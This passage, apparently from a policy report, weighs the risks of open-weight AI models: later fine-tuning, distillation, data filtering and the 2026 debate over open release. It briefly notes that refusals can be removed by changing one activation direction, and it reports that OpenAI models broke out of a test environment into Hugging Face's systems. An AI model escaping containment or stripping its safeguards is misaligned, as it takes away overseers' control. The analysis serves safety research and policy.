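The developer could repeat its tests as new teacher models and methods appear. The Code of Practice already lists watching software repositories and public forums as ways to monitor a model after release. But after release, the developer could do little about a bad result except warn people and help them defend themselves. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

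The risk from later training depends on how capable released models become. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they had tested was well below OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. If released models stay less than a year behind closed ones, a released model with similar skill should be available by about April 2027. Later models with the same skill would then pass any test that only compares them with existing released models.

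### Weights that resist further training

Some researchers are trying to release weights that are hard to train for harmful tasks. Refusals alone do not achieve this. Thinking Machines cites studies showing that a model's refusals are concentrated in its first few output tokens, and that changing a single direction in the model's internal activity can remove the refusals.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), whose work Thinking Machines cites, removed documents about weapons from the pretraining data. The resulting models did worse on tests of harmful knowledge but kept their other abilities. This approach suits fields such as biology, where much of the knowledge is specific experimental findings that a model cannot easily work out for itself.

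OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It roughly halved the text from several biology data sets when pretraining gpt-oss-120b, but not when pretraining its closed model o4-mini. After refusals were removed from both models, their biology scores were similar. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues saw a reassuring possibility that attackers would gain little by putting the missing biology text back.

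Filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, because a modifier can still restore the missing knowledge with further pretraining or give the model a search tool. Much of the biology gain in OpenAI's test came from the web browser.

Other methods are meant to erase knowledge from a finished model or make its weights resist tampering. Petropoulos and colleagues report that critics have found these methods either easy to get around or damaging to useful abilities, but think it is too early to dismiss the methods. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentions work with the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as another promising approach.

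None of this is likely to stop people from cheaply improving a released model's mathematics and coding. Filtering works best for removing specific facts, whereas s1 mostly learned to use knowledge it already had. Weights that resisted all further training would prevent such gains, but also the adaptation that makes released models useful.

### Limits on learning from closed services

Companies that sell access to closed models have more control than those that release weights, because they can watch how customers use the service and cut them off. They can also hide the model's chain of thought, and the Code of Practice refers to models whose chains of thought outsiders cannot see. Hiding it should make distillation much less effective, since the experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that the student model learns mainly from the chain of thought.

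Limiting how much customers can use the service would stop only the larger projects. The 1,000 worked answers used to train s1 contain roughly as much text as R1 generates while reasoning through 570 competition problems, and an ordinary customer who uses the service heavily could collect that much.

A company's terms of use can forbid training on its outputs, but they do not bind people who never agreed to them. For example, anyone can train on the published answers used to train s1 without using Google's service. A company also cannot recall its models' answers once they have spread across the web, as answers from OpenAI's models had by the time DeepSeek trained V3.

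Released teacher models weaken these limits further. R1 was a better teacher for s1 than the closed models were, and anyone can download it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with its full chain of thought visible, so it can also serve as a teacher, and no company can monitor that use. Releasing a strong reasoning model therefore makes other released models easier to improve, and testing only the new model does not measure this effect.

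In 2026 the American debate centred on Chinese companies. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported in July that US officials had accused some of them of copying American models. Amodei called for policy measures to deter distillation on an "industrial scale", arguing that it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would allow, and so partly evade American export controls. A university group buying 1,000 answers is a different problem, and measures aimed at large operations would mostly not affect such small projects.

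### The case for open release

Open release gained broad industry support in July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese released models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that released models let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own or paying the highest prices. They expect more competition to lower costs, and they want customers to keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

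They accept that the risks are "real and distinct", and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They respond that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. They also say that concentrating AI in a few closed systems creates "single points of failure". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in Fortune (2026), "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models."

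The signatories also defend distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. They want governments to address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures and to avoid sweeping restrictions on the technique.

Safety research gives these arguments some support. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study released weights directly. Closed models can also do damage. Axios reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

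Amodei rejects a ban and agrees with much of the letter, but disputes its claims about safety. Defenders can use a released model to find and fix a software flaw, possibly before an attacker exploits it. In biology, Amodei argues, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers may therefore depend on the field. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release to settle the question for each model.

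Developers also have options between keeping a model closed and fully releasing it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines suggests starting with limited access, then opening the model to more users and allowing fine-tuning through a hosted service before deciding whether to publish the weights. Customers of such a service can do much of what modifiers of released models do, but the company can monitor them and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells a hosted service of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

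Amodei calls released models without dangerous abilities a public good, and welcomes recent proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, from all testing. Under such an exemption, a developer could publish a small model untested, and another group could then train it on 1,000 worked answers, as Muennighoff and colleagues did.
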